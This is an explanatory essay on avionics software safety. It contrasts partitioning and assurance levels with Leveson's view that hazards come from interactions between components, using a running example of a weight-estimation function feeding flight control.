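# Why isolating components fails to contain hazards from their interactions and shared data

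## Components, partitions and assurance levels

A safety-critical system is one that can kill or injure people when it behaves wrongly, such as an aircraft's flight controls or a car's brakes. Engineers usually divide the software in these systems into components and isolate them from one another, so that a fault in an unimportant component cannot disable or corrupt an important one. Isolation also saves money. Software that lives depend on needs a lot of expensive checking, and other software needs less if it cannot interfere with the critical software.

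Regulators accept this practice, and airliners use it every day. Some safety engineers, of whom Nancy Leveson of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology is the best known, object that many accidents arise from interactions between working components. In their view, isolating two components is of limited use if the system depends on data passing between them. Most of the terms here come from civil aviation because its written rules for isolation are unusually detailed.

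### Hazards, failures and development errors

A motorised garage door has a beam of light across its opening, and the motor reverses if something breaks the beam while the door is coming down. The hazard is a descending door that would not stop for anything under it. A hazard is a state of the system that leads to a loss only when conditions around it are bad enough, such as, in this case, when a child is lying on the threshold.

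A failure is an event in which a part stops doing its intended job. The motor may burn out, so the door no longer moves (a loss of function), or the light sensor may stick and report a clear path even when something is in the way (a malfunction).

A development error is a mistake somebody made before the door left the factory. Suppose the designer put the beam half a metre above the floor, with adults and cars in mind. The sensor, motor and controller all work as designed, so nothing has failed, but the door still comes down on the child lying below the beam. Other development errors do end in a failure. For example, a controller that stores its count of openings in too few bits may run for 32,767 cycles and lock up on the next.

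The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) makes the same distinction in *System Design and Analysis* (2024), its guidance on certifying aircraft systems. Under this guidance, errors may cause failures or influence their effects, but they do not count as failures. Errors and failures also need different remedies. A spare sensor protects against a sensor burning out, but not against a beam at the wrong height, because the spare is installed at the wrong height too. Software does not wear out, so its faults are development errors, and a second copy of a program contains the same errors.

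### How the severity of a failure sets the level

For each of an aircraft's functions, safety engineers ask what would happen to the aircraft and the people in it if the function were lost or did the wrong thing, and they assign the effect to one of five severity classes. The FAA limits how often effects in the worst classes may occur. A catastrophic effect must have a probability on the order of one in a billion per flight hour or less, and no single failure may cause it. A fleet of 1,000 aircraft, each flying 3,000 hours a year for 30 years, would log 90 million hours, so at one in a billion per hour the chance of even one such event is about 9%.

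Engineers can estimate figures like these for hardware from failure rates and the number of spares, but this is harder for software. Testing every case can show that a simple device is free of errors. For integrated or complex systems, the FAA acknowledges that this may be impossible, because nobody can determine all the states the system and neighbouring systems can enter, or impractical, because there are too many tests to run. The FAA instead accepts development assurance, which is planned, systematic work that gives confidence that the developers have found and corrected their errors in requirements, design and implementation. The work must be more rigorous when a malfunction or loss could have worse consequences.

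That rigour comes in five assurance levels, from A down to E. The table lists the FAA's severity classes beside the levels in DO-178C, the aviation industry's standard for airborne software. The last two columns give the number of objectives developers must meet at each level, as listed by Rapita Systems, a company that sells software verification tools. "With independence" means someone other than the author must do the checking.

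| Severity | Typical effect | Allowed probability per flight hour | Level | Objectives | With independence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | Multiple deaths, usually loss of the aircraft | 10⁻⁹ or less | A | 71 | 33 |
| Hazardous | Large loss of safety margin; a few serious or fatal injuries | 10⁻⁷ or less | B | 69 | 21 |
| Major | Significant loss of safety margin or extra work for the crew | 10⁻⁵ or less | C | 62 | 8 |
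| Minor | Slightly more work for the crew | 10⁻³ or less (no analysis required) | D | 26 | 5 |
| No safety effect | Inconvenience | No limit | E | 0 | 0 |

The assurance level depends on the consequences of a failure, not on how hard the software is to write or how likely the programmers are to get it wrong.

Level A takes considerably more work than Level C, although it has only 71 objectives against 62. Roughly four times as many objectives need an independent checker, and some objectives are much harder to meet. At Level C, the tests have to execute every statement in the program. At Level A, they must also show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself, a criterion known as modified condition/decision coverage. Suppose the software gives a command only if the aircraft is airborne, the autopilot is on and the speed is above some limit. One test with all three conditions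 true will execute the statement. Level A needs at least three more tests, each making a different condition false.

The FAA funded the study *Software Assurance Approaches, Considerations, and Limitations* in the hope of finding something cheaper. In it, Heimdahl, Leveson and colleagues (2016) reported considerable uncertainty about whether the benefits of that coverage criterion justify its cost, and recommended keeping it until someone finds a better one. They found no alternative that could replace the standard as a whole (they looked mainly at DO-178B, the previous edition), and described the software it produces as "relatively free from errors, albeit quite expensive". Industry rules of thumb put output at about a dozen lines of code or fewer per person per day at Level A, and at several times that at Level C. Developers certifying a large program therefore have a strong reason to keep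 as much of it as possible out of Level A.

### One computer per function, or many functions on one computer

When the computer scientist John Rushby of SRI International reviewed the field in *Partitioning in Avionics Architectures* (1999), most aircraft still gave each function its own computer system, with separate systems for the autopilot, the autothrottle that controls engine thrust, and flight management. Engineers call this a federated architecture. Rushby pointed out that its great advantage is that it inherently contains faults. The computers share very little, so a fault in one function is unlikely to spread to another. The functions do exchange data, but designers can make the receiving function detect and tolerate a faulty source.

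Giving each function its own computers requires a lot of hardware. Flight functions have to survive the loss of a processor, so primary flight control typically has four or more computers, the autopilot three, and flight management two. By Rushby's count, the major functions of a large airliner could use as many as 50 processors. Even with this much hardware, there is surprisingly little flexibility. A spare for one function cannot replace a failed processor in another, so a single failure might keep the aircraft on the ground.

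Integrated modular avionics (IMA) replaces many of these boxes with a smaller set of shared computers, each running several functions. According to the European Space Agency's *Airbus A380* (2014), this halved the number of processor units across that aircraft's avionics. Aviation Today's *Integrated Modular Avionics* (2007) reports instead that Airbus halved the number of part numbers, or kinds of unit to stock, which may be a smaller saving. The same article reports that Boeing credits IMA with taking 2,000 pounds off the avionics of the 787, compared with similar earlier aircraft. IMA also reduces the wiring to install and maintain. Fleming and Leveson's *Improving Hazard Analysis and Certification of Integrated Modular Avionics* adds that IMA is commercially attractive because separate companies can each write an application and leave an integrator to combine them on one platform.

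A federated design can create hazards by putting interacting functions on separate computers, so the choice between it and IMA is not simply one of safety against cost. Thrust and pitch affect each other in flight, but for largely accidental historical reasons, designers gave control of thrust to the autothrottle and control of pitch to the autopilot, with nothing above them to coordinate the two. Rushby quotes the engineer Lambregts as saying that the autothrottle's speed control and the autopilot's flight path control constantly upset each other, badly enough in turbulence that pilots had a standard workaround. Rushby traces many of the confusing autopilot modes behind fatal accidents to this artificial separation.

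IMA brings its own risk, which is that functions on a shared computer can damage each other by accident. A faulty function might hog the processor and starve its neighbours, overwrite their memory, or send commands to equipment that belongs to them. One could reply that the neighbours would all go down together anyway if the processor died, so no sensible designer would put them on one processor if losing them all were catastrophic. Rushby's answer is that a function doing the wrong thing is often more dangerous than a function that has stopped. His example is the Mars probe Phobos I, lost, on his account, when data from a keyboard buffer overflowed into the memory of a critical flight-control function. (The more common account blames a faulty command from the ground that switched off the thrusters.)

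Suppose a Level C function shares a processor with a Level A function and nothing keeps them apart. A bug in the Level C function can then corrupt the Level A function, so the bug's worst consequence is the loss of the aircraft rather than a busy crew. Since the assurance level follows the worst consequence, the Level C function has to meet Level A, and so does everything else on the processor, however trivial. Rushby observed that this can even make aircraft less safe, because it discourages developers from adding useful extras such as continuous self-tests or advisory messages to the pilot.

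Partitioning gives each component a protected share of memory, processor time and devices, called a partition. Hardware and software together prevent the component from disturbing others through the resources they share. Developers can then assess each component by the harm it can do from inside its own partition. The partitioning mechanism itself must be at least as trustworthy as the most critical function it protects.

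Suppose the Level A function has 20,000 lines of code, the Level C function has 80,000, and Level C code costs a third as much per line. Without partitioning, the developers pay the Level A price for all 100,000 lines. With partitioning, they pay it only for the 20,000 lines of the Level A function and for the partitioning mechanism, say another 10,000 lines. The total is then equivalent to the cost of about 57,000 lines of Level A code, a saving of over 40%. If the Level C function had fewer than 15,000 lines, the mechanism would cost more than it saved, unless the developers could reuse it on other aircraft.

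Rushby advised partitioning functions that share a processor even when they all meet Level A, although some engineers have suggested that partitions are unnecessary in that case. He argued that it is much harder to show that software has no unintended effects on other functions than to show that it does its own job.

### Two functions and one shared value

The following example, invented and much simplified, will serve throughout. Two functions share one processor on an airliner, each in its own partition.

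The flight-control function turns the pilot's stick movements into movements of the elevator, the tail surface that pitches the nose up or down. If it goes wrong, the aircraft may crash, so it is Level A. The weight function estimates the aircraft's weight as fuel burns off, mainly for the cockpit displays and fuel planning. Its safety assessment covered those uses and rated it Level C, because the worst outcome identified was much more work for the crew.

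The flight-control function's only connection to the weight function is that it reads the current weight and adjusts its commands to suit, because a heavy aircraft responds to the elevator differently from a light one.

Partitioning works well against the faults it is designed to contain. If the weight function attempts a write to the flight-control function's memory, the hardware blocks it. If the weight function gets stuck in a loop, it uses up only its own share of processor time. But if it calculates a weight of 90 tonnes for an aircraft that weighs 190, that number still reaches the flight-control function, because the designers built the connection to carry the calculated weight.

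Everyone in this debate recognizes that such connections exist. Rushby remarked that functions in separate partitions are seldom completely independent, so a rule requiring each to be "unaffected" by the others needs an exception for intended communication. The FAA expects developers to write requirements that manage the interactions between systems, as well as to verify that faults stay contained. Fleming and Leveson dispute an assumption they find in current practice, that partitioning and an agreed specification of the signals passing between functions are together enough to isolate the functions from each other. They argue that this combination often fails when functions depend heavily on each other's data.

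Partitioning is meant to let developers build the weight function more cheaply, to Level C, without endangering the flight-control function. It does reduce the cost, but it may not keep the flight-control function safe. With only two functions and one shared value, a competent safety assessment would very likely notice that the flight-control function uses the weight. It would then either raise the weight function to Level A or make the flight-control function check the value before acting on it. An actual airliner has far more functions and shared values, and different companies write many of the functions, so safety there depends on how reliably people find the connections that matter.

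## The argument that safety is a property of the whole system

Leveson's case against relying on isolation rests on a claim about what safety is. She does not set the case out as a numbered argument, but her writings supply three premises and a conclusion:

1. Safety depends on how components relate to each other and to their environment, so nobody can judge it by examining one component alone.
2. Components that all meet their specifications can still combine to cause an accident.
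3. Isolation limits what components can do to each other through shared resources, but it has to leave open the interactions that the system needs in order to work.
4. Therefore, isolation cannot contain hazards by itself.

In *Engineering a Safer World* (2011), Leveson argues at length for the claims about relations and specifications. Fleming and Leveson add the claim about isolation when they apply her ideas to aircraft computers.

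### Reliability and safety

Leveson thinks much of safety engineering confuses safety with reliability. Reliability is the probability that something will do what its specification requires, for a given time and under given conditions. Safety is the absence of accidents, which are unplanned and unacceptable losses.

A chemical plant that makes its product on schedule for years while leaking poison into the air is reliable but unsafe. Old railway signals could be unreliable but safe. If the cable that worked the signal arm broke, a weight made the arm drop to "stop", so frequent breaks would have halted trains without causing collisions.

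Improving either reliability or safety can harm the other. A stronger pressure tank bursts less often but does more damage when it bursts, because the pressure is higher by then. The best protections against a nuclear bomb going off by accident also make it less likely to go off when it is meant to.

An engineer can measure a valve's reliability on a test bench, but in Leveson's view it is meaningless to ask whether the valve is safe without knowing which plant it will go into. She admits in a footnote that this contrast is slightly oversimplified, since heat or magnetic interference can change a component's reliability too. A tester can still specify a temperature range and test within it, but the conditions relevant to safety include whatever all the other components might do, which is much harder to specify.

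Leveson's favourite example of components combining badly is a chemical reactor in England, which the process safety engineer Trevor Kletz described in 1982. A computer controlled the flow of catalyst into the reactor and of cooling water to a condenser. Its programmers had been told that if anything in the plant went wrong, the computer should sound an alarm and leave all the controls as they were. A sensor reported low oil in a gearbox when the computer had just added catalyst and had only begun to increase the cooling water. The computer sounded the alarm and kept the water flow low. The reactor overheated, and a relief valve vented its contents into the atmosphere.

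The computer did what its requirements specified. Leveson calls this a component interaction accident, in contrast to a component failure accident, where something breaks. Partitions would not have prevented it, because the oil warning was supposed to reach the computer and the computer was supposed to control both flows.

The same thing could happen to the weight function and the flight-control function. Suppose the weight function's specification lets it freeze its estimate while the crew dumps fuel before an emergency landing, because the crew can read the fuel gauges instead. A frozen estimate is fine for a cockpit display, but the flight-control function would adjust its commands for an aircraft tens of tonnes heavier than the real one, even though both functions met their specifications.

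### Accidents as inadequate control

Most accident models describe a chain of events, each causing the next, and engineers try to prevent accidents by breaking the chain. Leveson, in *A New Accident Model for Engineering Safer Systems*, argues that the choice of causal links between events is largely arbitrary. In 1995 an American Airlines crew approaching Cali, Colombia, wanted to fly to a radio beacon called Rozo, which their chart labelled "R". The pilot typed R into the navigation computer, which selected a different beacon, and the aircraft turned towards the mountains and crashed. Leveson lists seven ways to explain the link between the request to fly to Rozo and the pilot typing R, from a rushed crew to the lack of an international standard for navigation databases. Each fits the same events, so an investigator who picks only one will miss the other six problems worth fixing.

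Her alternative, STAMP (Systems-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes), starts from safety constraints, which are conditions the system must maintain to stay out of hazardous states. An accident happens when the system does not adequately enforce them. Enforcement can break down because a component fails or because components interact unsafely.

The top-level constraint was that the reactor's temperature must stay below a limit. Once the designers chose to cool the reactor with a condenser, they needed a second constraint, that water must flow whenever the computer adds catalyst. Software operated the valves, so it had to enforce this constraint. Leveson suggests that the designers could instead have used a mechanical interlock that kept the catalyst valve shut unless the water valve was open. According to Kletz's account, some water was already flowing, so the interlock would have had to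 require enough water flow, not just an open valve.

Enforcing a constraint requires a controller, which may be a computer or a person. The controller needs a goal, a way to act, feedback, and a process model, which is its internal picture of the state of the thing it controls. Leveson traces most component interaction accidents to a process model that did not match reality. For example, when the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* left the Belgian port of Zeebrugge in 1987, its captain believed the doors to the car deck were shut, but they were open and the ship capsized.

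STAMP applies the same analysis to managers, regulators and legislators, who also act on their understanding of what is happening below them. The US military lost a Milstar communications satellite because of a typing error in the data that steered its launch vehicle. Several groups could have caught the error in testing, but none tested with the actual data because each thought another group was doing so.

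STAMP is hard to refute as a theory of what causes accidents, because an analyst can almost always find some constraint that an accident violated. A better test is whether STAMP helps engineers find hazards before anyone gets hurt, which is the purpose of STPA, the analysis method that Leveson built on it.

### Perrow's theory and the case for decoupling

Leveson credits the sociologist Charles Perrow with the term "system accident", which she used before "component interaction accident". Perrow developed his theory after the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. He thought two features make a system prone to such accidents. One is interactive complexity, which means components can interact in ways that nobody planned and that operators cannot see or quickly understand. The other is tight coupling, which means parts depend on each other so closely that a change in one rapidly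 affects the rest. Perrow concluded that systems with both features will have accidents nobody can foresee or prevent, and that people should not build them if those accidents would be extremely serious.

Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011), in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, accept Perrow's two risk factors but find his conclusion too pessimistic. They argue that he considered only one engineering remedy, redundancy, which adds complexity of its own. At the Fermi demonstration reactor in Michigan in 1966, a piece of zirconium installed as an extra safety feature broke off and blocked the flow of coolant, and part of the core melted. But engineers can also make a system safer by replacing hazardous materials, simplifying the design or decoupling its parts. Dulac and colleagues also point out that Perrow concentrated on failures that combine in unexpected ways, while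 the accidents Leveson describes can happen without any failure.

Other researchers had offered US air traffic control as a counterexample to Perrow, arguing that it is complex and tightly coupled but has very few accidents. Dulac and colleagues reply that it is safe because its designers deliberately decoupled it. The designers divided the airspace into sectors and flights into phases, and strictly limited how one controller hands an aircraft to the next. Controllers also keep aircraft far enough apart to leave time to correct mistakes. Dulac and colleagues infer this explanation from the system's layout and do not compare accident rates under different layouts, but it is plausible.

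*System Safety in Computer-Controlled Automotive Systems* names the separation of critical from noncritical software as a safety feature that deserves special analysis, so Leveson does not oppose separation as such. But the separation in air traffic control does more than a partition. Dividing the airspace reduces how much controllers have to interact, and spacing the aircraft gives them time to recover when an interaction goes wrong. Partitioning the weight function leaves the flight-control function just as dependent on the weight as before. To decouple the two, designers would have to make the flight-control function safe at any weight the aircraft might have, which would probably make the aircraft handle less well.

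Decoupling has limits too. Rushby's *On Emergent Misbehavior* includes the 2002 mid-air collision over Überlingen, Germany, among its examples. A controller noticed late that two aircraft were converging and told one crew to descend. The collision-avoidance equipment told that crew to climb and the other crew to descend. The first crew followed the controller, both aircraft descended, and 71 people died. Dulac and colleagues count the same type of equipment among the extra protections in air traffic control. The equipment gives pilots a second source of instructions, which helps only if they know which to follow when the two disagree.

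### What "emergent" means

Leveson calls safety an emergent property. This could mean that nobody can use facts about a system's parts to work out whether it is safe, or merely that safety is not located in any one part. Her example is the shape of an apple, which has no meaning in a description of a single cell but which she says can eventually be explained in terms of the cells. That suggests the second, weaker meaning, although she also calls such properties "irreducible".

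The garage door from earlier fits the weaker meaning, because its hazard follows from the parts and their arrangement. The sensor, motor and controller are not dangerous in themselves, but anyone who knows the height of the beam and what makes the door reverse can work out the danger to a child lying below the beam.

Rushby suspects that talk of emergence is "more glitter than substance". He thinks properties seem emergent only until somebody learns to explain them. For example, traffic jams seem to be more than the behaviour of individual cars until the modeller adds the rule that a fast car stuck behind a slow one has to brake.

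Leveson's premise needs only the weaker meaning, because an engineer who examines the sensor by itself will still miss the hazard. The difference between the two meanings affects whether engineers could ever establish safety component by component. In *Composing Safe Systems*, Rushby (2011) agrees with Leveson that most kinds of safety emerge from the interactions of many components, but he proposes a research programme for certifying safety from the components up. Engineers would use partitioning to remove unintended interactions, then verify the intended ones.

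In Rushby (2011), in *New Challenges In Certification For Aircraft Software*, he asks for a framework with three guarantees:

- Composability: adding a component does not destroy properties that the existing ones had.
- Compositionality: the properties of the system follow solely from those of its components.
- Monotonicity: replacing a component with a better one does not make the system worse.

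Fleming and Leveson object that Rushby's framework "may violate" the principle of emergence, presumably because it is compositional. If emergent properties cannot be derived from the parts, they are right, but the objection also applies to Leveson's own method. In her reactor example, she starts with a limit on temperature and ends with a rule about two valves, which is a requirement on one component. If components that each obey such rules could never make a safe system, there would be little point in deriving the rules. If "emergent" means only that safety is not located in one part, Rushby's framework is consistent with emergence, as long as each component's properties include what it needs from the others.

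The stronger objection to Rushby's programme is practical, and Rushby makes it himself. Suppose engineers verify that components A and B together have property P, and that A and C together have property Q. In logical notation:

A‖B ⊢ P and A‖C ⊢ Q

Even if components A and B together satisfy property P, the system may not satisfy it once C is added. C might disturb the interaction between A and B, for example by failing in an unexpected way. Or the full system might satisfy both P and another required property, Q, but lack some property S that nobody thought to require. Rushby attributes both problems to ignorance. In 2011 he considered it generally infeasible to guarantee critical properties component by component, and he noted that the FAA certifies only complete aircraft and engines because it needs to see how everything interacts.

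*System safety as an emergent property in composite systems* (Black and Koopman, 2009) describes an experiment on how well safety goals divide among components. Black and Koopman derived goals for the main subsystems of a partly self-driving vehicle from the vehicle's safety goals, then monitored both sets while it ran. The subsystem monitors caught some violations of the system goals but missed others, so meeting the subsystem goals did not guarantee meeting the system goals. The experiment covered only one vehicle and one way of dividing the goals, and Rushby thinks Black and Koopman had too simple a view of how local goals combine. Still, the result suggests that engineers can address part of system safety by working on components, but also need to check the whole system.

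### Whether the fault is only in the requirements

A sceptic could say that the premise about components meeting their specifications relies on a convenient definition. If the reactor overheated even though the software met its specification, the specification was wrong. Somebody made an error in developing the requirements, and the remedy is to write better ones.

Leveson accepts most of this. She attributes almost all software-related accidents to flawed requirements and says the solution lies in system engineering. Her argument also depends partly on her definition of failure, under which a component that does what its specification requires has not failed. Rushby avoids this problem by calling software correct if it meets its written requirements and perfect if it meets the requirements it should have had, so the reactor software was correct but not perfect.

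But it is often unclear whose requirements were wrong. NASA lost the Mars Polar Lander in 1999, most likely because its legs sent brief false signals as they unfolded during the descent, and the software treated these as a landing and shut off the engines. According to Leveson, the false signals were normal and expected, and the software engineers had been told that such signals would mean a landing. NASA could have prevented the early shutdown either by filtering the signals at the sensors or by making the software ignore them until the craft was close to the ground. The error was in how the legs and software interacted, so an engineer looking at only one of them had little chance of seeing it.

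Isolation also fails to contain faults in the requirements, because a partition does not stop a component from carrying out a bad requirement. More rigorous development would help only if someone involved asked what the rest of the system needed.

Leveson says that correct and reliable software can be unsafe because its requirements demand something unsafe, because they omit something necessary, or because the software does things beyond what they specify. Isolation does help with the last of these. If the extra behaviour is a stray write to another component's memory, a partition will block it.

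### Which interactions isolation leaves open

The three premises do not quite prove the conclusion. Even if components that meet their specifications can combine unsafely, and isolation leaves some interactions open, isolation could still block all the unsafe ones. The examples fill this gap because partitioning would have preserved the connections involved. The lander's legs sent their false signals along a connection meant for signals from the legs, and the oil warning at the reactor also arrived by its proper route.

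The premise about isolation understates the problem because it covers only the interactions that a system needs. In *Just-In-Time Certification*, Rushby points out that components can also interact through the physical thing they control. Elsewhere he gives the example of Concorde's tyres and fuel tanks. In 2000 a tyre burst during take-off from Paris, a piece of it struck the wing, and fuel poured out of a tank and caught fire. The designers had not wanted the tyres and tanks to interact, and partitioning inside a computer could not have prevented it.

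The weight function and the flight-control function could also interact this way. When the elevator pitches the nose up, fuel runs towards the back of the tanks. Unless the gauges correct for the tilt, the weight function will calculate a different weight, and the flight-control function will adjust its next elevator command in response. That command changes the pitch again, creating a feedback loop that runs through both the software and the moving fuel. Engineers who test either function alone will not find it.

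The conclusion is too strong in one respect, because isolation is sometimes enough. Rushby notes that partitioning alone can guarantee security properties that require only that no information flow from one place to another. If secret files might reach a public network, and the system has no need to connect the two, cutting every path between them removes the hazard. Many secure systems, however, need to release some information after a program has removed the sensitive parts. Partitions can ensure that nothing bypasses that program, but somebody still has to check that it removes the right things.

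## What a partition blocks and what it lets through

Rushby distinguishes spatial partitioning, which protects a component's memory and devices, from temporal partitioning, which protects its share of processor time.

### Memory and devices

Under spatial partitioning, software in one partition cannot change another partition's programs or private data, and cannot command another partition's private devices.

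The usual mechanism is a memory management unit, hardware that checks every memory address a program uses against a table. The table lists the locations the running partition may read and those it may write. Only the kernel, the small core of the operating system, can change the table, and it loads a different one each time it switches the processor to another partition. On most modern processors, programs operate devices by reading and writing particular memory addresses, so the same table also controls which devices a partition can reach.

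Rushby gives two spacecraft as examples of what can happen without this protection. The United States lost the Clementine probe when a software fault sent garbage over a data line that nothing policed, and a device on the line treated it as a command to fire all the thrusters without limit. The other is Phobos I, where Rushby relies on a 1989 report in *Nature* and a 1990 article in the *New Yorker* for the story of the overflowing keyboard buffer. If that story is right, a memory management unit could have stopped the overflow. If a faulty command from the ground caused the loss, as the more common account has it, partitioning would not have helped, because the command arrived through the channel meant for commands. (Corrupted memory was also among the faults alleged in a lawsuit over Toyota's engine-control software.)

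### Processor time

Under temporal partitioning, software in one partition cannot affect the service another partition gets from the processor or any other shared resource. This service includes the resource's speed and how often, how promptly and for how long the partition can use it.

The simplest mechanism is a fixed timetable, which might give a partition 20 milliseconds in every 100. The kernel sets a timer before handing over the processor and takes the processor back when the timer runs out.

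Device interrupts make it harder to guarantee each partition its processor time. Suppose a fuel sensor sends an interrupt, a signal that makes the processor stop what it is doing, while the flight-control function is running. If the kernel takes 10 microseconds to note each interrupt for later, a broken sensor sending 20,000 a second would use up a fifth of the flight-control function's time. Rushby thinks a strict timetable needs "draconian measures" against this. For example, the kernel can ignore interrupts meant for other partitions until their turn comes, or each partition can check its own devices when it runs.

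The timetable also restricts how partitions communicate. A partition cannot send another a request and wait for the reply, because a faulty partition might never reply. It has to leave the request in a buffer, continue with other work, and check for a reply the next time it runs.

### Rushby's Gold Standard

Rushby proposed a "Gold Standard" for judging partitioning mechanisms. A partitioned system should contain faults just as well as an imaginary system in which every partition has its own processor and devices, and dedicated lines carry all messages between partitions.

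This benchmark is useful to people who design partitions, but less useful to people who write software to run in them, because they cannot test their software on an imaginary computer. Rushby credits three engineers at Collins, an avionics company, with explaining an alternative Gold Standard, which requires the behaviour and performance of software in one partition to be "unaffected by the software in other partitions". Developers can then test a function on the real computer while the other partitions are empty, and it will run the same way when those partitions are full.

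That works for unrelated functions, but the flight-control function needs a weight, which an empty partition will not supply. Rushby suggests filling the other partitions with stubs, dummy programs that provide the expected data. The tests then show how the flight-control function behaves with the stub's weights, and it may behave differently if the real weight function sends something the stub never sent. This is why the alternative standard needs the exception for intended communication mentioned earlier, whose wording Rushby left to later work.

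The original Gold Standard needs no exception, because its imaginary system already has lines for messages. But meeting the standard doesn't rule out hazards from what those messages contain. If one of two separate computers joined by a cable could crash the aircraft by sending the other a wrong weight, a partitioned system that meets the standard could crash it in the same way.

### Unforeseen pathways and unforeseen behaviour

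In 2011, Rushby divided the unanticipated interactions behind most system safety failures into two classes: those that use a pathway nobody anticipated, and those in which a component does something unanticipated along a known pathway. Partitioning removes the unforeseen pathways but leaves the known ones open. For example, if an autopilot and a flight management system run on separate computers, a faulty autopilot could not destroy the flight management system's ability to calculate, but it could still send it bad data.

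The table shows how this works for some faults in the weight function.

| What the weight function does | Pathway | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Writes to the flight-control function's memory | Unforeseen | The memory management unit blocks the write |
| Sends its own command to the elevator | Unforeseen | The memory management unit blocks access to the device |
| Gets stuck in a loop | Unforeseen, then known | The timer ends its turn, but the weight stops updating |
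| Sends 90 tonnes when the aircraft weighs 190 | Known | The flight-control function receives 90 |
| Sends the correct weight from ten minutes ago | Known | The flight-control function receives the old weight |

The loop belongs to both classes. The partition protects the flight-control function's processor time, but the function now has an out-of-date weight, and its designers have to decide how it should respond.

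An efficient design passes the weight through a single memory buffer that the weight function can write and the flight-control function can read. Rushby warns that the receiver's developers must assume the sender can write anything, anywhere in that buffer, whenever the sender is running. Each pair of partitions also needs its own buffer. If the weight function and the fuel gauges shared one, either could overwrite the other's data before the flight-control function read it.

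Partitions enforce a configuration, which is a list of what each partition contains and which others it may communicate with. According to Rushby, this list runs to many megabytes on a modern aircraft. If an engineer adds a connection without thinking through its consequences, the partitions protect that connection just as reliably as the others.

Components that interact through known pathways can still be hard to integrate. Car manufacturers traditionally developed the engine and its controller separately from the transmission and its controller, although the two have to work together. In *Composition of Critical Properties*, Rushby writes that integrating them can take up to six months. He attributes the time to unanticipated consequences of their interactions and to low-level details such as message timing, rather than to the planned interactions themselves, such as the transmission signaling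 the engine to retard its ignition during a gear change.

### Noninterference

Computer security researchers ran into the same limit. In the 1980s, Joseph Goguen and José Meseguer defined a condition called noninterference, which holds when one user of a computer has no influence on what another user sees. Let *w* be the sequence of instructions that everybody's programs execute. User *u* does not interfere with user *v* if, for every possible *w*:

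view of *v* after *w* = view of *v* after (*w* with all of *u*'s instructions removed)

This is very close to Rushby's alternative Gold Standard and has the same problem. If *u* is the weight function and *v* is the flight-control function, removing *u*'s instructions stops the weight from updating, so *v* reads a different value. The condition therefore fails even when both functions work correctly.

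Di Vito (1998) rejected strict noninterference for this reason in *A Formal Model of Partitioning for Integrated Modular Avionics*, which presents a mathematical model developed for NASA. Di Vito thought that adding exemptions for permitted communication risked exempting too much. The model instead compares the partitioned system with an equivalent set of separate computers, much as Rushby's original Gold Standard does, and rules out any behaviour the separate computers could not produce.

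Rushby explains that noninterference is too coarse for partitioning. It can express that the weight function influences the flight-control function, but not whether it does so by sending a weight or by overwriting private data. A refined version of the theory can distinguish the two by adding a third component to represent the buffer. Information may then flow from the weight function to the buffer and from the buffer to the flight-control function, but not directly between the two functions. Rushby found the extra component artificial. It also doesn't distinguish a correct weight from a wrong one, since both go through the buffer.

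### Biba's rule against low-integrity data

Military security research at first concentrated on keeping secrets. Kenneth Biba turned to the problem of corrupted data in MITRE's *Integrity Considerations for Secure Computer Systems* (1977), written for the US Air Force. Biba gave every program and every piece of data an integrity level, based on how much damage its corruption could do. The strictest of the proposed policies has two main rules:

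- A program may read data only if the data's level is at least as high as the program's.
- A program may write data only if the program's level is at least as high as the data's.

Together, the reading and writing rules stop corruption from spreading to higher integrity levels. Suppose a program *p* reads data *d*₁ and then writes data *d*₂, and let *I* denote integrity level. The reading rule gives *I*(*p*) ≤ *I*(*d*₁) and the writing rule gives *I*(*d*₂) ≤ *I*(*p*), so *I*(*d*₂) ≤ *I*(*d*₁). The same holds for every further step, so information can never end up at a higher level than it started, however many programs pass it along.

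If we treat assurance levels as integrity levels, the Level A function in the running example breaks the reading rule by reading a Level C weight. The designers would have to raise the weight function to Level A or do without the weight.

Biba also described looser policies. Under the "low-water mark" policy, a program may read anything, but its own level falls to the lowest level it has read. The flight-control function would fall to Level C as soon as it read the weight, and could no longer command the elevator, a Level A device. Under the "ring" policy, levels stay fixed and programs may read anything but still may not write to a higher level, so each program has to check what it reads. Partitioning in the running example has much the same effect as the ring policy, and leaves any checking of the weight to the flight-control function's developers.

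Useful systems have to break the strict policy somewhere. In *Safety and Security Architectures for Avionics*, Laarouchi, Deswarte and colleagues consider a design in which critical software can send data to less critical software but can receive nothing back, not even acknowledgements. They reject it as too restrictive because some critical control functions need a view of the whole system to make consistent decisions. Even a security kernel, which is among the most trusted software on a computer, has to read the parameters that ordinary programs pass in their requests.

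Obeying the strict policy would not make the data correct either. Biba compared integrity in computers to integrity in people, who may stick to a poor standard. The policy is meant only to prevent later corruption, and it relies on somebody having already checked how each program behaves. If the designers raised the weight function to Level A, it would satisfy Biba's rules but would still freeze its estimate while the crew dumped fuel, if its specification required that.

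### Checking data on the way up

David Clark and David Wilson proposed a different approach for businesses in 1987. As Rushby summarises it, users can act on important data only by running approved operations, called well-formed transactions. The system may also separate duties, so that whoever selects a supplier cannot also authorise the purchase. Untrusted data, such as figures a clerk types in, can enter the protected records through a transaction that somebody has certified to either convert them into valid data or reject them.

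*Supporting multiple levels of criticality* (Totel, Blanquart and colleagues, 1998) presents an integrity policy for safety-critical systems, meant to stop design faults in less critical software from corrupting more critical software. Laarouchi and colleagues later adapted it for aircraft in a project with Airbus. Data may flow freely from more critical to less critical components, but can flow the other way only through a "validation object" that checks them first. The validation object must have the same integrity level as the component it protects. In the running example, the weight function could stay at Level C, but its checker would have to be Level A. This saves money only if checking a weight is much simpler than calculating one.

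Suppose the aircraft weighs 120 tonnes empty and may weigh at most 250. A checker can confirm that it received a number and reject 90 tonnes as impossible. If the aircraft can lose at most 2 tonnes a minute, even while dumping fuel, the checker can also reject a sudden drop from 190 tonnes to 150. But if somebody left 40 tonnes of cargo out of the figures before take-off, the weight function would report 150 tonnes from the start and reduce it at the normal rate, and the wrong weight would pass all these checks.

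A checker can also test whether data is too old to use. Rushby describes a proposal by the computer scientist Hermann Kopetz in which the sender attaches an expiry time to each value. If an engine's oil temperature can change by at most 1% of its range per second, and the receiver needs it to within 0.5%, an accurate reading is usable for half a second. If the flight-control function can tolerate an error of half a tonne, a correct weight is usable for 15 seconds when the aircraft is losing weight at its fastest rate. The checker would then detect a weight function that has stopped sending, but not one that keeps attaching new expiry times to a frozen estimate.

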